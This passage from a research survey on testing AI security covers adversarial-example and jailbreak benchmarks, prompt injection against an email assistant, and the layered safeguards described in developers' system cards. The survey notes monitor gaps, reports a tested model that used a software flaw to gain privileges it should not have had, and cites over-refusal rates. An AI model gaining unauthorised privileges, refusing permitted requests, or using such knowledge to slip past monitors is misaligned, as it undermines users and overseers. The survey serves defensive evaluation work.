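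In the model, "open" covers publishing the design, paying for reports, and promising not to sue researchers. A company could do the last two while keeping its design secret, but the model can't show how much of the benefit the company would get.

Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical test of their conclusion. Such a test would be difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if its owner had opened it.

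### What hiding one fact was worth

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) offer experimental evidence for secrecy in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They studied attackers who cannot query the target model and instead build adversarial examples against a stand-in model, hoping that the examples also fool the target. They tested whether it helps these attackers to know if the target has any defense.

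They ran nine attacks using 181 image classifiers, 18 of which served as stand-ins. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the target's error rate, averaged over all nine.

| Target | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| Undefended, ImageNet | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| Defended, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Defended, ImageNet | 1.7 | 4.0 |

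On average, attackers did better when the stand-in matched the target, with both defended or both undefended. A matching stand-in led to up to 4.7 times as much damage as a mismatched one against undefended targets, and up to 3.2 times as much against defended targets. Two of the weakest attacks did not always follow this pattern.

Earlier tests of these attacks used only undefended stand-ins, so they made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended stand-in added 4.61 points to the error rate of defended models, while the best attack with a defended stand-in added 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the ratio was 2.15. These ratios count only the errors that the attack added, which makes the difference look larger than it does in accuracy. The defended CIFAR-10 models' accuracy fell from 83% to 71% when the attacker switched to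 the better method, which is still a serious loss.

These figures show the value of choosing the right stand-in, which differs from the value of keeping the defense secret because an attacker may guess correctly anyway. Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of secrecy by comparing two games. In the first, the attacker and defender choose without seeing each other's choice. In the second, the attacker knows whether the target has a defense before choosing a stand-in.

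Knowing the secret helped the attacker very little. The largest gain for any attack was 1.04 percentage points, and there was no gain in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, knowing the secret gained the attacker nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet.

The secret was worth so little because attackers can predict what a sensible defender will do. Against the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM, the target's error rates were:

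| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended stand-in | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| Attacker uses a defended stand-in | 29.82% | 29.47% |

The defended model makes fewer errors than the undefended one, whichever model the attacker uses as a stand-in for the target. The attacker can therefore assume that the target has a defense and use a defended stand-in, even if the defense is secret. On ImageNet, secrecy helped slightly because the defender could use an undefended model about 12% of the time, which left the attacker unsure whether the target was defended.

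Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding whether a model has a defense is beneficial. Their results support this, but the benefit is tiny against an attacker who considers the defender's incentives. It is much larger against one who wrongly assumes there is no defense. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who made that mistake would lose more than 12 points.

The experiment also assumes that the company keeps its model secret and limits queries tightly enough to stop other kinds of attack. An attacker who could send even a few queries might discover that the model has a defense. Attackers also did not need to know which defense they faced, since examples made against one defended model often worked on models with different defenses.

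### Short attacks and long searches

The two studies can both be right because they address different questions. Fenaux and colleagues hid one fact about each model and measured the damage from an attack. They kept the models fixed, so nobody found and repaired flaws. Park and Park asked who would find a flaw first if people could choose where to look. Secrecy can make an attack harder today and leave flaws in place for longer.

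Suppose a system has one flaw. If the design is public, attackers would find it at a rate of once a year and researchers at a rate of four times a year. Secrecy halves the attackers' rate but cuts the researchers' rate by 90%. If a researcher finds the flaw first, the owner fixes it immediately. With these invented rates, the chance that an attacker gets there first is:

| Time since launch | Public design | Secret design |
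|---|---|---|
| One month | 7% | 4% |
| One year | 20% | 33% |
| No time limit | 20% | 56% |

The secret design is safer for the first month but more dangerous over a year, so a company planning to use a defense for a few weeks has more to gain from secrecy than one that will rely on it for years.

The result depends on secrecy discouraging researchers more than attackers. If secrecy slowed both groups by the same proportion, the secret design would be safer after a month and after a year, and no worse in the long run. Park and Park's model gives a reason to expect researchers to give up first, because they have less to gain. Legal restrictions may have the same effect. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI products prohibit or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and a university researcher is more likely than a criminal to obey them.

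Nobody has measured these rates for an AI system. In the MELON test described earlier, an attacker who knew nothing about the defense still succeeded about three times out of four, which gives some idea of the short-term benefit of secrecy.

### What AI developers disclose

Leading developers publish an outline of their safeguards and withhold the details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model in September, is an example. Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance, so OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent misuse.

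The card describes several layers of protection. A fast classifier scans conversations for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics. It passes anything suspicious to a second model, which blocks any answer it classifies as prohibited. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate check assesses whether it is harmful. OpenAI may also restrict or ban accounts repeatedly used to seek dangerous help.

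The card also lists gaps in a separate monitor that looks for harmful actions the model takes without the user's permission. The monitor does not cover one of the interfaces programmers use to access Astra, and on another it can't automatically pause the conversation for some kinds of request.

OpenAI calls this account of its safeguards a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details such as "information potentially useful to attackers". OpenAI also withholds the detailed scenarios it used to study biological attacks, because they could help someone carry one out. In November 2026, it published a shorter overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers protections from training through public release.

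Anthropic also publishes the general design of its safeguards. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of protections for more dangerous models, Anthropic described its threat model and layers of defense. It also identified threats that it considered less likely and said the standard did not require strong assurance against them. A February 2026 risk report covered safeguards and security controls as well as the model's abilities, and the company expects to publish such reports every three to six months.

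The two companies' published designs have a similar structure. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguard for Claude Opus 5 first checks the model's internal activity in all conversations, then sends suspicious conversations to a language model trained to classify them.

Developers differ in what they make public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for publishing its rules for model behavior and its system prompts, and OpenAI for strong external testing.

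Attackers can learn from an outline roughly what they face, and outside researchers can learn what to ask about. But researchers can't use it to rebuild the defense or check how well it works. OpenAI withholds details such as its internal safeguard policies, which define what the system should block. It could rewrite these policies after a leak, but not as easily as it could replace a cryptographic key.

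### Reasons for withholding more

Besides warning that disclosure could help attackers, companies argue that they will have less reason to invest in new technology if competitors can copy it. Hall and colleagues reply that software companies made the same argument against openness in computer security, but openness grew anyway and did not appear to cripple the industry. Park and Park point out that secrecy also lets companies hide flaws. A reader usually can't tell which of these motives explains a particular omission.

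Hall and colleagues describe two problems that are harder to solve using experience from computer security. The first is that an AI system's behavior depends on its training data, which may contain private information. Ordinary software usually keeps private data separate from the program, so its owner can publish the code without the data. Publishing only an AI model's parameters doesn't fully solve this, because people may be able to extract some of the training data from the model.

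People can also exploit a published metric. If a company reveals exactly how it scores suspicious behavior, users can adjust their behavior to get a better score without becoming less dangerous. Hiding the metric prevents this but also makes it harder for outsiders to discover that the metric is biased or measures the wrong thing.

### Disclosure in stages and in confidence

A company can also reveal information gradually. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer and allows time for a fix before publishing, so the flaw stays secret only while secrecy is most useful.

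OpenAI is following the early stages of this process for flaws that Astra found in other organizations' software. During testing, the model found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain privileges it should not have had. OpenAI told the maintainers and offered patches, but withheld the product names and attack details because some systems might still be vulnerable.

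The same process is harder to apply to flaws in AI models. Hall and colleagues ask whether someone who finds that a model reveals private records from its training data should tell the developer, the owner of the data, the people in the records or all of them. These groups may also disagree about what to publish. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models", and a jailbreak may have no complete fix. Researchers who had to wait for one might never be able to publish.

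Another approach is to publish one component and keep the rest of the system secret. When NIST chooses new cryptographic standards, it requires competing designs to be fully public so that experts can attack them. Companies then use the tested designs in products that they otherwise keep secret. An AI developer could similarly let outsiders study a type of classifier while hiding the exact version and settings it uses in its product. The outsiders' results would reveal general weaknesses but wouldn't show how well the finished product resists attack.

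Developers can also give selected evaluators the design in confidence. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, reports that OpenAI gave US and UK government testing bodies access to non-public tools and design details, which allowed more thorough testing than public information would have.

OpenAI used two levels of access when testing Astra's safeguards. Its own testers could see the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four private testing companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, but OpenAI does not describe them as having the same access to the model's reasoning and policies. These companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's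 criteria, which required an attack to get past the rules without making the model much less capable.

The difference in access may help explain why only the internal testers reported new jailbreaks. But the two groups may also have differed in effort, computing power and timing, and it is unclear from the card whether the internal testers' jailbreaks met the criteria used for the outside companies. So the comparison can't show how much the extra information helped.

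Park and Park's model suggests a reason to favor confidential access. It assumes that examining a closed system is equally hard for everyone. A developer that shares its design only with trusted testers makes the search easier for well-meaning people but not for malicious ones. Park and Park did not analyze this case, but their reasoning implies that confidential access should make a well-meaning person more likely to find a flaw first.

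Confidential testing still gives up some benefits of openness. A few chosen testers are likely to miss flaws that a larger, more varied group would find. They may also hesitate to criticize a company that could hire them again, and other developers can't learn from results that stay private. Each additional tester could also leak the design, so the company still needs a defense that would work even if the design became public.

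## What existing benchmarks and standards fix, and what they leave open

Evaluators could avoid many mismatched comparisons if they all ran the same published test. Researchers who study image classifiers mostly do this, but those who study language models choose among several popular tests, each of which holds different things constant. Laws and official standards mostly leave the choice of test to the developer.

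### Four attacks that need no tuning

By 2020, researchers had good advice on testing defenses, including Carlini and colleagues' checklist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow that advice could overestimate robustness, because researchers still had to tune the attack for each new defense. They designed AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, to work without tuning. An image counts as a failure if any of the four fools the classifier.

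The first two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the wrong size can make the attack fail. The new versions start with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. They halve it when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, they continue from the best image found so far.

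These two attacks differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the standard loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident, as it did in the ballot classifiers described earlier. The other uses a loss based on the network's raw scores:

−(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_w is the highest score of any wrong label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Suppose a network is given a picture of a cat and scores "cat" 10, "dog" 7 and "fox" 4. The loss is −3/6, or −0.5. If the network's designer multiplied every score by 1,000, the predicted labels would stay the same, but the confidence in "cat" would round to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient would become zero. This loss would still be −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

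The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that needed much more computation. They also tested nine randomized defenses, using a modified AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. All nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

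Each of the four attacks, used alone, would have missed some of these failures. One network labeled 89% of images correctly under the cross-entropy attack but none under the attack with the new loss. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79% to 20%.

### What RobustBench admits

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard. The attacker knows the whole network and tries to cause any wrong label. The perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, depending on the ranking, and on ImageNet it is 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm. The maintainers run the attack themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures. Separate rankings measure accuracy on images with ordinary kinds of corruption, without an attacker.

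RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, classifiers that make random choices, and classifiers that run an optimization loop on every input. These closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack tests such defenses reliably, so admitting them would fill the ranking with inflated scores. As a result, nobody can use the leaderboard to find out whether, for example, a random purification step works.

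AutoAttack can also fail on defenses that the rules allow. It therefore prints a warning of possible gradient masking when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the other three attacks. Croce and colleagues added this check because of one defense whose designers had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%.

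For this reason, the leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives the accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other gives the lowest accuracy anyone has found within the threat model, including with attacks adapted to the defense.

The second column decided first place in the main CIFAR-10 ranking. As of April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models. The top-ranked model had 73.71% robust accuracy. The second-ranked model was the same network with an added component called MeanSparse, which appeared to raise robust accuracy to 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. The same happened with another CIFAR-10 network and on CIFAR-100, where an apparent gain of two points became a small loss. The losses may not be real, since the original networks have not necessarily faced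 equally well-adapted attacks, but the gains clearly disappeared under the adapted attack.

The ranking also shows slow progress. An undefended network has 0% robust accuracy, an adversarially trained network from 2018 has 44%, and the best network from early 2021 has just under 67%. The current leader dates from 2024, and none of the 98 models is newer. AutoAttack itself is still in use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), a paper on a new training method, describes it as the reference benchmark's standard tool.

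### What the image standard leaves out

RobustBench shows each model's accuracy on ordinary images but not how accurate a similar network would be without the defense. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models from four RobustBench rankings. In the rankings that use ℓ∞ budgets, robust models were less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models with the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half the models, Bunzel used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches alone, the gap on CIFAR-100 is 14 points and the other two change little.

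*VanillaBench* also shows how easily readers can misuse the ranking. It names the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, citing its AutoAttack figure of 75.28%, but the ranking used a lower figure that put the model second.

Some researchers consider the test too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the 8/255 budget is unrealistically large, because simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. It also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many qualities, cites these criticisms and uses weaker attacks instead. AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, so it could hardly distinguish between them.

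A weaker attack is reasonable for ranking ordinary models, as long as nobody mistakes the result for worst-case robustness. The argument from detection is less convincing, because AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detectors, since the models on the leaderboard don't have any. If a developer adds a detector, the attacker can search for images that fool both the model and the detector, as Uesato and colleagues did with the PixelCNN detector.

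A larger limitation is that each ranking covers only one norm and one budget. Talluri tested leading models under several norms and found that their robustness to their worst norm was 23.5 points lower than their average robustness. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, because attackers may make other kinds of changes.

A shared implementation prevents many errors. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public libraries often contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that researchers enforce computing budgets inconsistently. Two teams that run AutoAttack at its fixed settings avoid both problems.

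### Three benchmarks for language models

No language-model benchmark fixes as much as RobustBench does. HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether an attacker can get harmful answers from a chatbot. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), tests prompt injection against agents that use tools.

| | RobustBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | 510 harmful behaviors | 100 harmful behaviors | Set actions, such as sending data to the attacker |
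| Knowledge | Everything | Depends on the attack | Recorded but not fixed | Open |
| Capability | Fixed budget | Depends on the attack | Any text in the user's message | Text in material that tools return |
| Effort | At least AutoAttack | Depends on the attack | Queries recorded, no limit | Open |
| Judge | The correct label | A trained classifier, with a separate check for copyrighted text | Llama-3-70B | A program |

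*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) aimed to replace the differing tests that researchers were using. Earlier papers had used at least nine setups and rarely compared the same attacks. *HarmBench* also found that the length of the answers could change attack success by up to 30% when the judge searched for refusal phrases, but papers did not use a standard length. It fixes the length at 512 tokens and has the model always choose its most likely next token, so that chance doesn't affect the answers.

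HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker asked. If the attacker asks for a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, and the model tries to write one, the attack counts as successful even if the code doesn't work. This separates the model's willingness to help from its competence, but it also means the score doesn't measure how much useful help a criminal would get.

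The first version of the benchmark compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Some methods needed access to the model's parameters, others only sent it text, and others reused attacks made against a different model. An average over all 18 therefore doesn't describe any particular attacker. None of the attacks worked well on every model, and each model did badly against at least one of them.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) fixed the requests and the judge but deliberately did not fix the attacks, because they expected a good attacker to use different methods against different defenses. Anyone who submits an attack must provide the text of the jailbreaks and say what access they needed. Attackers may not change the system prompt or write the beginning of the model's answer, although both are possible with an open-weight model.

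Their first results show how much this leaves open. Four attacks were tested on Llama 2 with the same requests and judge. A popular hand-written jailbreak and an attack that used a second model to rewrite requests both succeeded 0% of the time. GCG, the gradient-based attack, succeeded 3% of the time, and a hand-tuned template combined with random search succeeded 90% of the time.

The recorded effort can also be an underestimate. The template attack needed an average of 25 queries per request on Llama 2, compared with 256,000 for GCG, but Chao and colleagues didn't count the queries used to design the template and find a good starting point for the search.

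HarmBench and JailbreakBench can also give different results for the same attack on the same model. HarmBench reports a 31.8% success rate for GCG on the smallest Llama 2 chat model, about ten times JailbreakBench's 3%. JailbreakBench attributes its low figures for GCG mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. It also cuts answers off at 150 tokens, less than a third of HarmBench's limit. A developer could report either figure and truthfully say it came from a standard benchmark.

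JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, to expose models that refuse too much. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them, which makes its low attack success rates less impressive. The maintainers flag a defense only if it refuses more than 90%, so one that refused 85% would appear on the leaderboard without a warning.

AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases with planted instructions, and a program judges whether each attack succeeded. According to Talluri, GPT-4o completed 69% of the ordinary tasks in the original tests, and 45% when there were planted instructions. AgentDojo lets researchers add their own attacks, so "tested on AgentDojo" can refer to either its built-in attacks, which MetaSecAlign almost always withstood, or a long adaptive search, which defeated MetaSecAlign.

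### How much the benchmarks cover together

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues checked whether several narrow benchmarks together cover the field. The researchers, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers. They then merged different names for the same attack (GCG alone had 29), which left 2,521 distinct attacks.

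They sorted these into a grid with four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the kind of protection the attack bypasses. They then read the documentation of HarmBench, AgentDojo and InjecAgent (another prompt-injection benchmark) and marked the cells each one tests.

| | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images and other media | Planted instructions | Model internals |
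|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | – | – |
| Hijacked tools | – | – | – | – | AgentDojo, InjecAgent | – |
| Leaked information | – | – | – | – | AgentDojo, InjecAgent | – |
| Disrupted service | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or four without the two that HarmBench covers only partly. Three more benchmarks, including JailbreakBench, add no new cells. No benchmark tests attacks that disrupt a service, although one published attack makes models generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still giving the right answer. A company that pays for those tokens could lose a lot of money even if no model produces harmful text.

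The 25% figure depends on counting every cell equally. The six covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types in the researchers' classification, because most research is about jailbreaks. Iyer and colleagues reply that the 80% figure measures what researchers have studied, not what is dangerous. That is fair, but an equal count doesn't measure danger either. The empty row and column are stronger evidence of a gap than the 25% figure, since they would stay empty however one divided the rest of the grid.

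The paper says the three benchmarks share no cells, but its own table puts AgentDojo and InjecAgent in the same two. The researchers also report finding no attacks in the literature for one of those cells, leaking information through planted instructions, even though both benchmarks test such attacks. A second language model assigned 80.5% of a sample of 200 attacks to the same cell as the first, so the counts for individual cells are approximate. The benchmarks' positions are more reliable because people assigned them by hand.

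### Describing a test in a standard form

Another way to make results comparable is to standardize the description of a test and let researchers choose the test itself. Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose this in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models through their prompts and of defenses against them. They want each paper's threat model in a form that a computer can read. For the attacker, it would record:

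- the goal, such as extracting private data or misusing a tool;
- knowledge of the model;
- capabilities, such as the number of queries and access to other language models;
- whether the attack has to avoid detection;
- whether it takes one message or several, or arrives through other material;
- the budget in tokens, computing, time or money.

A similar list for the defender includes where the defense acts, whether it changes over time and how much delay it may add. Hong and colleagues also provide software that can run any combination of model, attack and defense and log the costs. To repeat a result, another team would need the same model, attack, defense, sample of requests and judge. If two papers differed in only one of these five, a reader could attribute a difference in their results to that part or to chance.

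A standard description doesn't make a test stronger. A researcher can accurately fill in "black-box, one message, ten queries" even though a serious attacker would try more than that. People also have to supply the information, and Hong and colleagues complain that public collections of jailbreaks rarely record what access an attacker needed or what the attack cost. The labels in their own collection of 445,752 jailbreaks cover only whether the text is a jailbreak, where it came from and which tactic it uses.

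In February 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published version 0.7 of a method for testing jailbreaks. MLCommons states that the method is not a benchmark, and it includes no leaderboard. It applies to attackers who can only send a chatbot a single message. Test designers first classify attacks by how they work, assigning each to exactly one category, and then choose examples from every category. This should stop them from filling a test with whichever jailbreaks are easiest to collect.

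The method also requires evaluators to run each system with and without the attack. Suppose one chatbot gives harmful answers to 20% of plain requests and 30% of disguised ones, while another goes from 2% to 30%. Both have an attack success rate of 30%, but the disguise made a much larger difference to the second. Evaluators must check the judge separately for each family of attacks, because a judge that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate on one family.

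MLCommons wants prompts that anyone can regenerate exactly, so that results stay comparable over time. This makes its method better suited to tracking known attacks than to estimating what an attacker could achieve by watching the system's replies and trying again.

### What official documents require

A requirement is testable if two competent evaluators could check the same system and agree on whether it passes. "At least 60% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255" would be testable. RobustBench supplies the measurement but not the 60% threshold. Official documents on AI security tend to call for secure systems without specifying how to measure security.

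NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning provides a shared vocabulary, so a developer and a customer who both use it can tell whether they are discussing the same attack. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no minimum score.

The EU's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Unlike in machine-learning papers, "robustness" in the Act mainly concerns errors and faults, and deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. Developers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't specify a particular attack, an attacker's budget or an acceptable success rate. Talluri cites work by Panfili and colleagues, who compared Article 15 with researchers' terms and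 found legal difficulties in turning the article into standards.

The Act leaves the detail to technical standards, and a developer who follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were late.

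Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Article 55 requires their developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, using standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art. Compliance with this duty is easier to check, because a regulator can ask for the records. But HarmBench and JailbreakBench are both standardized protocols, and their results for the same attack on the same model differed tenfold.

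ETSI, a European standards organization, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025 as TS 104 223. They require developers to analyze threats, including attacks specific to AI, and to test systems for security before release. An auditor can check that a threat model and a test report exist. But the requirements set no minimum strength for the attacks used in testing, so a developer could comply by running either a fixed list of old jailbreaks or months of adaptive attacks.

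The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, is more technical. It explains how to use formal methods, including mathematical proofs like the certificates described earlier, to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its users still have to decide which changes to an input matter and how much robustness is enough. A general standard has good reason to leave these decisions open, because they depend on what the system is for, but a claim to follow the standard is incomplete until the developer states those decisions.

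### When the test becomes the target

The main objection to any fixed test is that developers will prepare for it. This probably happened in JailbreakBench, where a popular hand-written jailbreak succeeded on 90% of requests to the open-weight model Vicuna but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked that template because it was well known. A different attack, which combined random search with its own hand-tuned template, still got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 78% of the requests.

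JailbreakBench publishes successful jailbreaks partly so that developers can train models to resist them. This training may make the models safer, but it makes those jailbreaks less useful for testing the same models.

HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviors for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning on the test set. JailbreakBench forbids attacks and defenses from using its judge, because an attack could otherwise be optimized to fool the judge instead of the model. Both rules depend largely on researchers' honesty, because the behaviors and the judge are public. JailbreakBench's maintainers also reserve the right to read submissions and flag those with many false successes.

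Attack designers can also overfit. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers kept testing new attacks on the same two well-known defended networks, until the best attacks on one of them differed by only a few hundredths of a point. RobustBench offers more than 80 networks for download so that people can test an attack more widely.

RobustBench's main answer to the objection is its column for adapted attacks. This worked for the MeanSparse models, where outside attacks removed gains that existed only under AutoAttack. But such corrections are rare. Only four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have a best-known accuracy more than one point below their AutoAttack result. AutoAttack may be accurate for the kinds of defense that the leaderboard admits, or few people may have tried hard to attack the other models.

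Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses. Overfitting to the test matters much less when it is used this way, because a failure still counts against a defense and a pass means only that the defense is ready for an adaptive attack. JailbreakBench allows adaptive attacks by accepting any attack on any defense, but this means that two defenses on its leaderboard may have faced attackers of very different skill.

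## What a complete test specification contains for a security-critical system

Benchmarks and official standards leave much of the attacker undefined, so a company that claims its product is secure has to define the rest, which it can do in a test specification. The specification records what another team would need to repeat the test and judge whether the claim still holds.

Government testing bodies have published outlines of test specifications. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025, and its list of publications up to September 2026 shows no newer edition. To prevent users from misusing a model, the paper recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether these measures are enough. In the first step,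 for example, a rule that users may not use the model for cyberattacks, which an evaluator cannot test, becomes a testable requirement that the safeguards prevent this.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In January it was still asking the public for ways to measure the security of AI agents (Federal Register, 2026). A new draft of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), open for comment until December 18, builds on the taxonomy described earlier. It focuses on attacks on agents and is meant to inform later standards. Another November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how much advanced AI increases what people can do, not whether a stranger can hijack an agent. Evaluators can therefore take the headings of a specification from official guidance but have to work out most of the entries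 themselves.

### An example: an assistant that reads email

In this invented example, a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's email, writes replies and attaches files from the customer's cloud folder. Anyone can send the assistant text by emailing the customer. A detector screens incoming email for planted instructions, and a separate program asks the customer to approve any file going to a new address. The company advertises "1% attack success".

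| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Release 4.2, including the language model, its instructions, the detector, the approval program and the mail tools, but not the mail provider's spam filter |
| What needs protection | The customer's files and login codes, and control over what goes out in the customer's name |
| Harm | Minor: an unrequested message to the attacker. Serious: phishing messages to the customer's contacts. Severe: a file or login code reaches an outsider |
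| Entry points | The subject, body and attachments of emails from the attacker |
| Knowledge | Three levels, from nothing about the defenses to a full copy of them. The attacker never knows what the customer will ask the assistant to do |
| Permitted changes | Any text and any attachment up to 10 MB, but no changes to the customer's request, other people's emails or the company's software |
| Budget | Up to 80 hours of expert work and $5,000 of computing to prepare, then 1, 10 or 100 emails to each customer |
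| Secrets | A random marker around each email, and the credentials that give the assistant access to the mailbox |
| Judge | A program that checks outgoing mail, with people rereading a sample |
| Usefulness | Tasks completed with and without attacks, harmless emails blocked, and approval requests per day |
| Results | Successes in 300 scenarios, with 95% intervals |
| Excluded | Stolen passwords, dishonest customers, tampering with the model's training, and text that customers paste in themselves |

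### The system and the harm

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to cover every component of a system, because an attacker who knows everything about the model may know nothing about the software that prepares its inputs. The choice of components to test also affects the result. Leaving out the spam filter makes the test harsher, because the filter would have stopped some attacks. A rival tested with its filter could therefore report a lower attack success rate for an equally vulnerable assistant.

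A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. If the email company also sells a plan without the approval program, that plan needs its own test.

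Narisetty and colleagues say an agent's defenses should protect the integrity of its actions and the confidentiality of the data it can reach. The specification should also grade harms by severity, because an average success rate can hide the worst ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December, describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attackers tried to make it do five things, from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. They succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. Stealing the files had a low success rate but would do great damage. Running a malicious program had a high success rate and was also dangerous, since it could enable further attacks.

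### The attacker's access and knowledge

Narisetty and colleagues treat an agent's built-in instructions and its user's requests as trusted and everything else as untrusted, including web pages, messages from other agents and the agent's own stored memory. Memory is easy to overlook when listing entry points. If the email assistant kept notes between sessions, an attacker could plant an instruction that took effect in a later session, and a test that began every scenario with an empty memory would miss the attack. Users can also paste in an attacker's text without realizing it. The email company explicitly excludes that case, so its customers know the test doesn't cover it.

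Apruzzese and colleagues recommend replacing "white-box" and "black-box" with perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each named component. They also want authors to specify whether the attacker can read or change each component, and exactly what output the attacker sees. For example, an attacker who emails an AI assistant usually sees nothing unless the attack works, but can also buy an account, send attacks to it and watch everything the assistant does.

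An attacker may know a lot about the product but little about the victim. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates access to the model from knowledge of the particular target, such as its file names and the user's exact task. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests agents with automated prompt injections, gives its attacker both the user's task and the harmful goal. The paper calls this threat model deliberately permissive and justifies it by arguing that once a model resists most fixed attacks, the remaining question is whether any technique can break it.

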